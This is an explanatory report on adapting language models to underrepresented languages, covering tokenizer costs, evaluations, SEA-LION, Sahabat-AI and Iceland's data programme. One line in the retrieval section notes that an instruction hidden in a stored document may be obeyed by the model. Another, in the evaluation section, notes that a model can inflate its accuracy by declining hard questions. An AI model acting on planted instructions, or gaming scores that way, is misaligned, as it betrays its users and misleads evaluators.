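# National and regional data partnerships for adapting AI models to underrepresented languages and local conditions

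## Why AI systems work worse in some places, and how they are adapted

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in very large collections of writing, mostly from the web. English dominates those collections, and a handful of other languages supply most of the rest. General models, meaning those made for worldwide use, therefore work best in the languages and countries that produced most of their data. This is true of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and of open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma, whose parameters anyone may download. A model's weaker performance in other languages and places is its coverage gap. Governments, universities, telecom firms, foundations, AI companies and language communities have tried to narrow this gap through data partnerships, in which two or more of them pool or license local data for fitting a model to one place or language.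 Most of these efforts change an existing model, the base model, which is what local adaptation means here. People usually call an adapted model national or "sovereign" when a government backs it for its own country.

Countries spend very different amounts on language resources. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, reports that Slovakia has spent about €30,000 a year on its national text corpus since 2002. Lithuania now spends almost €10 million a year on language resources, and in 2022 Spain allocated €1 billion over five years.

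### Resource levels

A language's resource level is a rough grade for how much usable digital data it has. In an influential early grading, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted languages into six classes. It used the number of Wikipedia pages in each language as a proxy for unlabelled text, and also counted labelled datasets, in which people have marked the right answers.

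| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The number of speakers explains less of this than one might expect. The paper opens with two official languages that have 29 million and 18 million native speakers, but one has 2 million Wikipedia articles and the other has 5,500.

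The classes were always crude and are now out of date. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) gives Sinhala as an example of class 0, the group with "exceptionally limited resources". Yet in *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages*, Zheng (2026) used a Sinhala corpus of 304 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). More recent work tends to grade languages by their volume of web text. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) sorted 101 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The top seven each had more than 100 billion tokens, at least ten thousand times as many as any of the bottom 36, which each had 10 million or fewer.

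### How a tokenizer makes some languages dearer

Before a model can process text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 100,000 to 260,000 tokens. Developers usually build this vocabulary from sample text by repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. Common English words become single tokens. A script that rarely appears in the sample gets few merges, so the tokenizer splits its text into single characters or even bytes, and one character in most Indian scripts takes three bytes.

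The usual measure is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found a fertility of 1.22 for English and 8.97 for Amharic with the tokenizer of GPT-5. Fertility is an awkward basis for comparing costs, though, because languages pack different amounts into a word. Zulu often puts into one word what English spreads over several. Somide's per-word ratio to English is 2.26 for Zulu and 1.85 for Yoruba. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, used the same tokenizer but counted all the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and got 1.62 for Zulu and 3.14 for Yoruba. The texts differ too, but the order flips, and a user pays for the whole message. The ratio that matters for cost is therefore

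P = (tokens for a text in language L) / (tokens for the same text in English).

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured this ratio on 2,009 sentences professionally translated into Indian languages. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, an English sentence takes 26.09 tokens on average, and the ratio is 1.57 for Hindi, 5.01 for Odia (the language of the eastern state of Odisha) and 13.72 for Santali in its own script, Ol Chiki.

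Suppose a company runs a customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, and each chat in English uses 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. The monthly total is 80 million input tokens at $2.50 per million and 40 million output tokens at $10 per million, which costs $600. If another language needs P times as many tokens for the same text, the bill is P times as high. The context window, the most the model can take in at once, is 128,000 tokens in this example and fits 1/P as much text in that language.

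| Language | Tokens per sentence | Sentences that fit the window | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 4,900 | $600 |
| Hindi | 41 | 3,100 | $940 |
| Odia | 131 | 980 | $3,000 |
| Santali | 358 | 360 | $8,200 |

The chat lengths are assumptions, and a fixed set of English instructions in every request would shrink the gap. Answers that need more tokens also take longer to arrive, because a model produces them one token at a time. Training costs more too. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that doubling the tokens quadruples the training cost, because a model compares every token with every other. That estimate is probably too high, because developers normally cut training text into blocks of fixed length, so twice the tokens means about twice the blocks and about twice the cost.

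These differences come from the tokenizers rather than the scripts themselves. GPT-4's older tokenizer needed 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, while its successor needs 1.57 times as many. A tokenizer from Sarvam AI, an Indian company, has a ratio of 1.43 for Odia and 1.81 for Santali. Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also have high ratios. Yoruba had the highest ratio on GPT-4o's tokenizer of the languages in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), and the paper points to its diacritics and its scarcity in training text.

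Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the number of tokens per word and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 African languages. Amharic had by far the highest ratio, yet GPT-4o averaged 59% on three benchmarks in it, compared with 37% in Wolof, which has a low ratio. The evidence is limited by the small number of languages and the use of a per-word ratio, but it suggests that cost and competence are separate problems. A better tokenizer makes a language cheaper to use, but competence depends mostly on how much of the language the model saw in training.

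### Two measurements from 2026

Chen and Jumelet's study, from October, measured one narrow skill in many languages. Their test holds 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in a single inflection, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". A model scores a point if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%. Chen and Jumelet tested six families of open-weight models, both as base models and after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer.

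In the seven best-resourced languages, the largest base model of each family got 97% to 99% right. In the 36 worst-resourced languages, those models got 62% to 69% right, and their post-trained versions 61% to 66%. The gap between the two groups of languages is 30 to 35 points in every family. TinyAya, which Cohere designed with low-resource languages in mind, had the widest gap among the base models, though it is also the smallest of the six.

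That headline figure somewhat overstates the problem most data partnerships face. The bottom group includes Gothic and other languages that nobody speaks any more. Gujarati, Welsh and Breton are one group higher, where the base models averaged 83%, about 15 points below the top group. The test also covers only whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects, and a model could master that but still write badly in other respects.

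The April study, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026), was much more demanding. In it, 22 model configurations translated 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English. Three of the eight chains were high-resource, including one through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian. The two low-resource chains ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then compared the returned English with the original and scored it out of 100. Because the judge reads only English, it doesn't need to be fluent in languages such as Guarani.

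Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the only closed model tested, averaged 93.0 on the high-resource chains and 79.4 on the low-resource ones. The open-weight Qwen3.5-397B averaged 90.8 and 64.4, and its low-resource score was the second best. The gap between the two models was about 2 points in high-resource languages such as Japanese and German, but 15 points in low-resource ones.

Each text went through five translations in a row and errors accumulated, so a single translation into Hausa would be more accurate than these figures suggest. To validate their method, Skorobogat and colleagues showed that it ranks models almost exactly as users do on LMArena, a site where people vote on answers, but they made that comparison in only seven languages, all well-resourced. It is still unknown whether the scores would match the judgments of Quechua speakers.

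### The same gap outside standard written language

A model makes more errors the more its conditions of use differ from those in its training data. Language is the most visible of these differences. Even a product made for a country can fail to account for how people there write. Sarvam AI's first tokenizer, Sarvam-1, represents Hindi in its own script more compactly than the other eight tokenizers that Arimbur and colleagues tested. But many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters, and on that text it was the worst of the nine. Dialects raise a similar problem, since most written text is in the standard form. A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings of standard speakers will also do worse with a regional accent on a bad phone line.

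A model may process a question about local law correctly but lack the fact needed to answer it. Skorobogat and colleagues classified the errors that one large Qwen model made on INCLUDE, a set of questions that test regional knowledge on subjects such as the driving test. In Bengali, more than 96% of the errors came from missing or wrong facts. Medicine is likely to show the same pattern, because diseases, available drugs and treatment guidelines differ between countries, and most published records come from a few of them. Weather models involve no language, but they are also trained on past observations. A model with a good worldwide score can be of little use where stations are sparse or where farmers need a specific forecast, such as the date the monsoon rains will begin.

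### Ways to adapt a model, from cheapest to dearest

Retrieval is the cheapest method because it doesn't change the model. The system searches a store of local documents, such as statutes or crop prices, and adds relevant passages to the prompt. This requires up-to-date digital documents and a search tool that works in the local language. If the search misses the right page, the model falls back on what it learned in training, and even the right page may not help if the model handles the language poorly. Tokenization also limits how much text fits in the prompt. Somide calculates that a 128,000-token window holds about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic. Câmara warns that anyone who can edit a stored document can hide an instruction in it that the model may follow.

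Fine-tuning continues the training for a short while on selected examples of requests and good answers. A few thousand careful examples can change a model's style and format. Facts are harder. Câmara, drawing on earlier experiments, writes that models take up new facts slowly through fine-tuning and make up more falsehoods as they absorb them. Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves the tokenizer as it was, so the language costs as much as before. (Câmara founded a company that is developing its own models and so has an interest in the argument, but the experiments are other people's.)

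Further training can also erase earlier abilities. When Chen and Jumelet compared Gemma 4 31B before and after post-training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 14.5% of all test items and from wrong to right on only 2.9%. Among items on which the base model had been equally confident, the odds of a loss were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the languages with the least data than in those with the most. But the net loss, as a share of above-chance ability, ranged from 1.4% in TinyAya to 30.9% in Gemma 4, which suggests that the loss depends heavily on the training recipe and that a careful team can avoid most of it. The study covers general models, whose makers do post-training mainly in languages with plenty of data. A team that fine-tunes on Icelandic runs the opposite risk, of harming the model's English or its safety training.

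In training on human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely. This method suits politeness, tone and unwritten local norms. It usually costs more than a set of written examples because it takes many hours of work from fluent speakers, and from doctors or lawyers when the subject requires them. Raters can reward only what they can judge. If there are few raters, or they differ from the eventual users, the model will fit the raters' tastes, and they may choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy correct one. Chen and Jumelet's post-trained models had been through both fine-tuning and preference training, so their results don't show which of the two caused the harm.

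Continued pretraining resumes the model's original training, in which it learns to predict text, on a large body of local writing. Teams usually use it when the base model barely covers the language, and it lets them extend the tokenizer with new tokens. Zheng did this for seven languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Northern Sami. Each new token needs a starting set of numbers to represent it. Zheng used a bilingual dictionary to find the English tokens closest in meaning and took a weighted average of their numbers before training on the local text. Compared with random starting numbers, this improved the recognition of names by 2.6% and the labelling of parts of speech by 0.5%, with no significant loss in English. The technique worked on mBERT, a small 2018 model that labels text but does not write it, so it is unclear how much a current chatbot would gain.

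The obstacle is usually that text is scarce or bad. Zheng's corpus for Manx came to one million tokens. Kayser-Bril describes how enthusiasts filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia for years with gibberish from poor translation tools, in a language that has few other sources to offset it.

Training from scratch gives a team control over everything, including the tokenizer and the licence. By contrast, Meta's terms require anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama 3.1 to begin its name with "Llama". Training from scratch also needs by far the most data. Qwen 3's developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times the size of Zheng's Sinhala corpus. A small language cannot supply that much text, so a team must either build a small model or fill most of the training mix with other languages, which removes much of the appeal of starting from scratch. A locally built vocabulary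 can also be narrow. Tucano, a Brazilian model, tokenizes Portuguese very compactly but replaces up to half of the text in non-Latin scripts with a marker for "unknown".

### What a fair test compares

Reliability is how consistently a model is correct and safe in the conditions where people use it, and an average score can hide how often a model fails. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 79.4 on the low-resource chains. Skorobogat and colleagues also counted how many texts were fit for use, using a standard method that deducts points for each error and sets the pass mark at 80. On the high-resource chains, 97.0% of Gemini's texts passed. On the low-resource chains, 59.2% did, compared with 32.0% for the next-best model, Gemma 4 31B. The pass rate is more useful than the average to someone who has to act on a single translated message.

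Other checks require few resources. Câmara suggests asking a system the same question in ten new sessions and counting the different answers. He also suggests including questions that the model cannot answer, and reporting accuracy together with the share of questions it attempted. If accuracy is reported alone, a model can improve its score by declining hard questions.

Testing whether local adaptation helped requires two comparisons. Comparing the adapted model with its own base model isolates the effect of the local data, and comparing it with the best general model available shows whether it is worth using. A model that climbs from 40% to 55% has gained from its local data, but a health ministry should still choose a general model that scores 80%. An adapted model may also beat every rival because its base model was already excellent, rather than because of the local data.

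Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can be misleading. When Chen and Jumelet measured the probabilities that the Llama 3 8B base model gave to sentences, the correct sentence got the higher probability 81% of the time. When they asked the model in a prompt which sentence was correct, it scored 55%, barely above chance. Fine-tuning that taught it only how to answer such questions could therefore look like a large improvement in grammar. A tester can avoid this by using the instruction-following version of the base model, or by scoring probabilities for both models.

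The choice of test also matters. Skorobogat and colleagues found that six model configurations ranked almost the same on a translated mathematics exam as on an English one, so a higher score on the translated exam may reflect better mathematics rather than better command of the language.

The comparison with general models also goes out of date quickly. A team that had built a tokenizer that needed fewer tokens than GPT-4's for the same Hindi text would have lost most of its advantage when GPT-4o was released.

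## Southeast Asia: Singapore's SEA-LION models

AI Singapore is a government-funded research programme based at the National University of Singapore. Since November 2023 it has released a series of open-weight language models called SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network. The languages vary by version, but the current models focus on Indonesian, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino, Burmese and Tamil, which is an official language of Singapore.

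Singapore's National Research Foundation funds SEA-LION. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, put the budget of the national language model programme at S$70 million. That sum also covers a second family of models, MERaLiON. Tan called SEA-LION "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards" and described it as a base model that understands its region.

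### From its own model to other developers' models

AI Singapore trained only the first version of SEA-LION from scratch. Every later version starts from a model that another developer had trained on far more text than AI Singapore could collect.

| Version | Year | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | None (3 and 7 billion parameters) |
| 2 | 2024 | Meta's Llama 3 |
| 3 | 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 |
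| 3.5 | 2025 | AI Singapore's own Llama-based version 3 |
| 4 | from 2025 | Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3, the Swiss model Apertus |
| 4.5 | May 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, Google's Gemma 4 |
| 4.8 | September 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 |

*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made version 3. The team ran small trials of 10 billion tokens each to choose a data mixture, and settled on 55% Southeast Asian text, 25% English and 20% computer code. It then continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens in those proportions, including the English to keep the models from losing abilities they already had. For fine-tuning, the team used 16.8 million pairs of requests and answers. Some came from native speakers, and Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 generated about 5 million.

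The team adapted Llama and Gemma in much the same way, so its results show how much the choice of base model matters. On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own benchmark, Llama's score for language tasks in Tamil rose from 15.4 to 43.6, which was still below Gemma's score of 52.3 before adaptation. Gemma's score rose to 58.8. Gemma's tokenizer may be one reason for its higher scores. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, the team found that it had more tokens for the region's languages than rival models' tokenizers did.

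### What the adoption of Qwen shows

The Qwen-based model came out in November 2025. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025), it can run on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that it ranked first on the SEA-HELM leaderboard among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. Alibaba supplied the base model and technical support, while AI Singapore contributed regional data and ran the evaluation.

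TechNode presented this as a move away from Meta, and no main version since 3.5 has used Llama. But AI Singapore had already built a version 4 model on Gemma 3, and it kept that model alongside the new one. In *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, Ho (2026) saw the change as part of a contest between American and Chinese companies for regional business. The later releases don't show a lasting move to either side. Version 4.5, which team member Montalan (2026) announced in May, came in one edition built on Qwen and another on Gemma. Version 4.8 uses an American base model again.

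AI Singapore can change suppliers this easily because its training data and benchmark work with any base model. However, it cannot easily replace the supply of strong open models. The 100 billion tokens added for the Singapore version equal just 0.3% of what Alibaba had already used to train Qwen3-32B. Alibaba cannot take back weights that others have already downloaded, so an end to open releases would harm AI Singapore gradually, as the existing models aged. Apertus reduces this risk somewhat because Swiss public institutions built it, but AI Singapore's version has only 8 billion parameters.

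SEA-LION's dependence on Qwen now extends beyond the base model. According to its model card, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* was trained only by distillation and merging. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", in this case another Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The card also warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to whoever deploys it. AI Singapore publishes separate safety models, called SEA-Guard.

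### How AI Singapore trained version 4.8

Version 4.8 comes in two sizes, a 30-billion-parameter model based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and a 120-billion-parameter model based on Nemotron 3 Super. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The smaller model uses 3 billion and the larger uses 12 billion.

The team assembled a corpus of 150 billion tokens and relied less than before on ordinary web text. Each dataset has a sampling weight, which sets how often training draws on it relative to the others. Sets of instructions and answers in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese have a weight of 10 each. Datasets for code, mathematics, science, general reasoning and Thai medicine have a weight of 2.5 each. The rest is translated text that pairs English with Khmer, Lao, Javanese and other languages, at a weight of 2 or less. The team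 used each pair in both directions so that the model would link the two languages instead of learning them separately.

**Continued pretraining.** The 30B model trained on all 150 billion tokens, but the 120B model trained on only 33.5 billion. Each run used 32 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, the first for 114 hours and the second for 187:

32 × 114.23 = 3,655 chip-hours for the 30B model

32 × 186.65 = 5,973 chip-hours for the 120B model

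At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the chip time would cost about $11,000 for the smaller model and $18,000 for the larger. A common estimate of the arithmetic is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 2.7 × 10²¹ operations for the smaller model and 2.4 × 10²¹ for the larger. The larger model therefore took 63% more chip time for slightly less arithmetic. At that pace, training it on the full 150 billion tokens would have taken about five weeks, which may be why the team stopped early.

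**On-policy distillation.** In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to imitate them. The student then never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher doesn't make the same ones. On-policy distillation starts from an answer that the student itself has written. At each token of that answer, the teacher gives the probabilities it would have assigned to the likeliest next tokens. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The measure of the distance between them is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

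D = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) ),

where p(w) is the student's probability for a candidate token w, q(w) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the candidates.

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens. The student assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the teacher assigns 90% and 10%. D is then 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, D falls to 0.04. D rises most when the student assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher. The student then generates new answers with its updated parameters, and the cycle repeats.

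The teacher for both sizes was NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. Up to 3,000 copies of the task software ran at once and put the student through more than 100,000 sessions, including conversations, multi-step tasks and debates between personas. The team also mixed in ordinary fine-tuning examples, split equally among English and the region's main languages. These examples matter because the student can learn from the teacher only abilities the teacher has, and NVIDIA did not design the teacher for Burmese or Tamil in particular.

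Distillation took 12 hours for the smaller model and 24 for the larger. If the number of chips had stayed the same as at the start, this would have added about 860 and 2,700 chip-hours, bringing the total for both models to about 13,000 chip-hours, or $40,000 at the same assumed price. That total excludes failed experiments, salaries, data preparation and NVIDIA's spending on the models that AI Singapore started from.

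Finally, the team merged each model with one of NVIDIA's finished models. The simplest way to merge two models of the same design is to take a weighted average of every parameter. Merging can restore abilities that further training has weakened, but it can also weaken what the model has just learned. Ng and colleagues saw both effects in version 3 when they merged general instruction-following models into their Llama model. Its Thai conversation score rose from 50.3 to 58.9, but its score on Tamil language tasks fell from 46.6 to 35.4.

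### The benchmark and its makers

SEA-HELM, the Southeast Asian Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is the main test for all of these models. Researchers from AI Singapore, the National University of Singapore and Stanford University introduced it in *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri et al., 2025). It initially covered five languages and five areas: standard language tasks, instruction-following and chat, grammar, culture, and safety. Native speakers helped plan and write the tests, and the instructions are in the language being tested. AI Singapore has since added Malay and Burmese, along with more questions on culture, general knowledge and safety.

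Because some tasks are easier to guess than others, SEA-HELM rescales each score so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

100 × (score − chance) / (maximum − chance).

A model that answers 40% of four-option questions correctly therefore scores 20. SEA-HELM averages the task scores within each ability, then the ability scores within each language, and then the language scores.

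The original version ran each model once. For version 4.8, AI Singapore ran each model eight times and averaged the results. It also used bootstrapping, drawing questions at random from the test, with repeats, to make 2,000 alternative versions. The range containing the middle 95% of the resulting scores shows how much the outcome depends on which questions were in the test. But the main results for version 4.8 are given without these ranges, so it is hard to tell which small differences are real.

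AI Singapore makes both the benchmark and the models, and several people, including Yosephine Susanto, have worked on both. Outsiders can rerun the tests because the code is public. Still, a team that knows a benchmark well may unintentionally choose training data and methods that suit it, and AI Singapore also decides which abilities the benchmark tests.

### What version 4.8 gained and lost

AI Singapore collected these scores on 15 September 2026.

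| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | SEA-LION 30B | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | SEA-LION 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.23 | 10.61 | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Tamil | 22.50 | 33.14 | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Thai | 62.90 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Vietnamese | 60.72 | 64.86 | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| Filipino | 55.53 | 61.82 | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Malay | 58.00 | 62.09 | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Indonesian | 65.36 | 65.87 | 70.78 | 73.10 |
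| **Average** | **46.89** | **51.57** | **49.30** | **63.44** |

The 120B model improved by 14 points on average. Burmese and Tamil, the two languages in which NVIDIA's model had been weakest, account for about three-fifths of the gain.

The 30B model scored 4.7 points higher than Nemotron 3 Nano, the model the team started from, and 5.5 points higher than Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (46.06), which the team merged in at the end. Nano is the fairer baseline because it is the better of the two models that were combined. The adapted model did slightly worse than Nano in Thai.

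The 30B model also scored lower than Nano on some abilities. It scored 49.0 on questions about Thai culture, compared with 50.7 for Nano and 65.6 for Lightning. Its safety score in Indonesian was 46.1, down from 54.4 for Nano. The 120B model declined on fewer abilities, but its Indonesian safety score dropped by 6 points and its score for generating Filipino text dropped by 5.

The Burmese result is less impressive when broken down by ability. Scores rose from 18.0 to 61.7 for following instructions and from 2.3 to 43.5 for understanding, but only from 14.6 to 15.7 for text generation, which covers translation and summaries. Someone who needs a model to write good Burmese would notice little improvement. Tamil shows the same pattern, with understanding up from 17.9 to 80.0 and generation up from 34.8 to 37.7. Part of the larger gains may come from the model learning to answer in the required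 format, because SEA-HELM gives no credit for an answer without the right label in front of it.

The published scores cover only the finished models, so it is also unclear which stage of training helped most. The 120B model gained three times as much as the 30B model with less than a quarter of the pretraining tokens. AI Singapore attributes this to the 120B model's greater capacity, but the two also differed in their base models and in the length of distillation.

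Its engineers identify two limits. The first is NVIDIA's tokenizer, which they kept and which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A billion tokens of Tamil training data thus contain only about a fifth as much text. They put off changing the vocabulary because they would also have to change the parameters that represent each token. SEA-HELM doesn't cover Khmer or Lao, so its scores don't reflect the damage in those languages. The second limit is that the engineers expect diminishing returns from simply adding more data.

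The other limit is that the pretraining corpus has no dedicated Filipino data. The fine-tuning examples do include Filipino, and the 120B model's overall Filipino score still rose by 4 points. The engineers attribute the improvement mainly to what the model learned from other languages. They don't yet know how much adding Filipino text to the pretraining corpus would help.

### How the models compare with general ones

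AI Singapore compared version 4.8 only with NVIDIA's models, so the results don't show whether it is the best model available for Burmese or Tamil.

Other results suggest that it isn't, at least for Burmese. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Burmese test of understanding, reasoning and generation that is now part of SEA-HELM. Google's Gemma 3 27B, a general model from 2025, scored 48.1 on it, and the much larger Qwen 3 235B scored 54.3. The 120B SEA-LION's scores for the same three abilities average only about 25. The scores come from different versions of the benchmark, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Aung and colleagues also found substantial gains from fine-tuning on Southeast Asian languages. The most likely explanation is that NVIDIA's model started so far behind in Burmese that even a large gain could not make up the difference.

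Newer general models are probably further ahead. In *gemma4 SEA*, an anonymous tester ran Gemma 4 31B on SEA-HELM's knowledge questions and reported an average of 82.4 over six languages, with 81.2 in Burmese. The 120B SEA-LION averages 69.0 over the six languages for which it has knowledge scores and scores 34.6 in Burmese. The tester may have reported plain percentages instead of rescaled scores, but rescaling for four-option questions would still give Gemma about 77 on average and 75 in Burmese. The result covers only one ability, and the evidence is weak because the tester is anonymous.

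*DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), the best outside comparison, covers version 4 and uses existing tests professionally translated into 12 Southeast Asian languages. The table gives average results for the eight languages the paper classes as low-resource, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Javanese. For translation, a lower number is better.

| Model | Maths | Science | Reading | Summaries | Translation errors |
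|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4 27B | 83.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (its base) | 83.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 29.7 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.4 | 86.1 | 81.7 | 36.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.4 | 82.6 | 80.3 | 34.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 33.2 | 3.5 |

*OpenSeal* (2026) reports that SEA-LION scores about the same as its base model, although AI Singapore trained SEA-LION on about 500 billion additional tokens. The closed models score well above both, except for GPT-5.6 Luna's low score in reading. Han and colleagues explain that GPT-5.6 Luna often paraphrased when the task was to copy a phrase from the text.

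The comparison is partly unfair to SEA-LION, because its additional training data did not include Javanese, Sundanese, Cebuano or Ilocano, which make up half of the low-resource group. But the data did include Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino, and the two models were level in those languages too. The tests are also translations, mostly from English, so they measure little local knowledge. The study comes from Google, which makes both Gemma and Gemini. Han and colleagues conclude that regional training "remain[s] a vital strategy", but their own figures provide little support for this.

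*SEA-NLI* (2026) tests whether a model can tell if one statement about a Southeast Asian culture follows from another. In one set of results, Gemma 3 27B scored 87.2 in the regional languages, the SEA-LION model built on it scored 87.5, and the SEA-LION model built on Qwen3-32B scored 89.0. So the choice of base model mattered more than the adaptation on these questions about culture too, although the Qwen model is also slightly larger.

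These results suggest that adaptation helps a great deal when the base model is poor in a language and very little when it is already good. Moving from Gemma and Qwen to Nemotron may therefore have led to a larger improvement over the base model without giving users a better model.

### Use in practice and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI

An organisation may still prefer SEA-LION to a stronger closed model because it can run SEA-LION on its own computers, keep its data there and change the model as it likes. AI Singapore has also shared more than a trillion tokens of text in 13 regional languages and dialects, Computer Weekly reported. Other developers can use this text with any base model.

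There is little evidence of everyday use. More than 200 teams registered for a regional competition to build applications in 2025, according to Tan. The projects AI Singapore promotes include a complaint tool for workers in Thailand, described in its *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the 17 editions of AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* showed a total of about 7,600 downloads in mid-2026, a count that normally covers the previous month. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy can serve thousands of people or none, but the number is small for a region of nearly 700 million.

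The best-known model built on SEA-LION is Sahabat-AI ("close friend"), which two Indonesian companies, the ride-hailing and payments group GoTo and the telecom firm Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, started with AI Singapore's help. According to GoTo's model card, *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1 base*, Google trained Gemma 2, AI Singapore continued the training with 200 billion tokens to make SEA-LION version 3, and GoTo and AI Singapore then added about 50 billion more for Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese. The resulting model is still under Google's Gemma licence.

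The developers fine-tuned the model on about 448,000 pairs of requests and answers in Indonesian, 96,000 in Javanese, 98,000 in Sundanese and 129,000 in English, according to NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct*. GoTo used the model in Dira, the voice assistant in its app.

In October 2026 GoTo released a 27-billion-parameter model for Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak, this time building directly on Google's Gemma 3 instead of on a SEA-LION model. *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public* (Yeo, 2026) reports that GoTo gathered text from universities, government agencies and media organisations, and worked with Universitas Sumatra Utara to collect contemporary Batak. The training text totalled about 65 billion tokens, including 40 billion in Indonesian and 10 billion in the four regional languages. Further pretraining took five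 days on 64 H200 chips, or 7,680 chip-hours, about twice as many as AI Singapore used to pretrain its 30B model. Training on instruction data that GoTo had developed with local universities took another three days.

GoTo's chief data officer, Ofir Shalev, told Yeo that the new model had the highest overall score across the five languages among open models of similar size. It also beat GoTo's earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Yeo attributes the improvement to more extensive training on Indonesian data, though the newer base model may explain part of it. GoTo ran these tests itself. It already uses the model to help merchants sign up for GoFood, its food-delivery service.

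## Iceland: supplying language data to foreign AI companies

Iceland has mostly tried to get AI developers to adapt their own models to Icelandic, by giving them text, corrections and tests, whereas AI Singapore downloads other developers' models and changes them itself. About 350,000 people speak Icelandic, too few to make it a commercial priority for a large AI company. Jóhanna Vigdís Guðmundsdóttir, who headed the country's language technology centre, Almannarómur, said in OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* that building software at home was not enough, because Icelandic had to be in "the software and applications people use every day".

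### The language technology programme

Iceland had language data to offer because the state had already paid for years of work on language technology. In 2014 parliament unanimously passed a resolution on the status of Icelandic in the digital age, and a five-year language technology programme followed, ending in 2023. The culture ministry had Almannarómur, a private non-profit, manage the programme. Almannarómur made agreements with SÍM, a consortium of universities, public institutions, companies and other organisations, which did the research and development.

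SÍM produced large text collections, spelling and grammar checkers, and software for speech synthesis, speech recognition and translation. The government paid the full cost of these core projects. Companies that built Icelandic into their own products could reclaim half of their eligible costs. Members of the public gave thousands of hours of recorded speech through a website, in a campaign that had the president as its patron. Firms such as the bank Landsbankinn have also given data. The government published everything the programme produced under licences that let anyone use it for free, including in commercial products.

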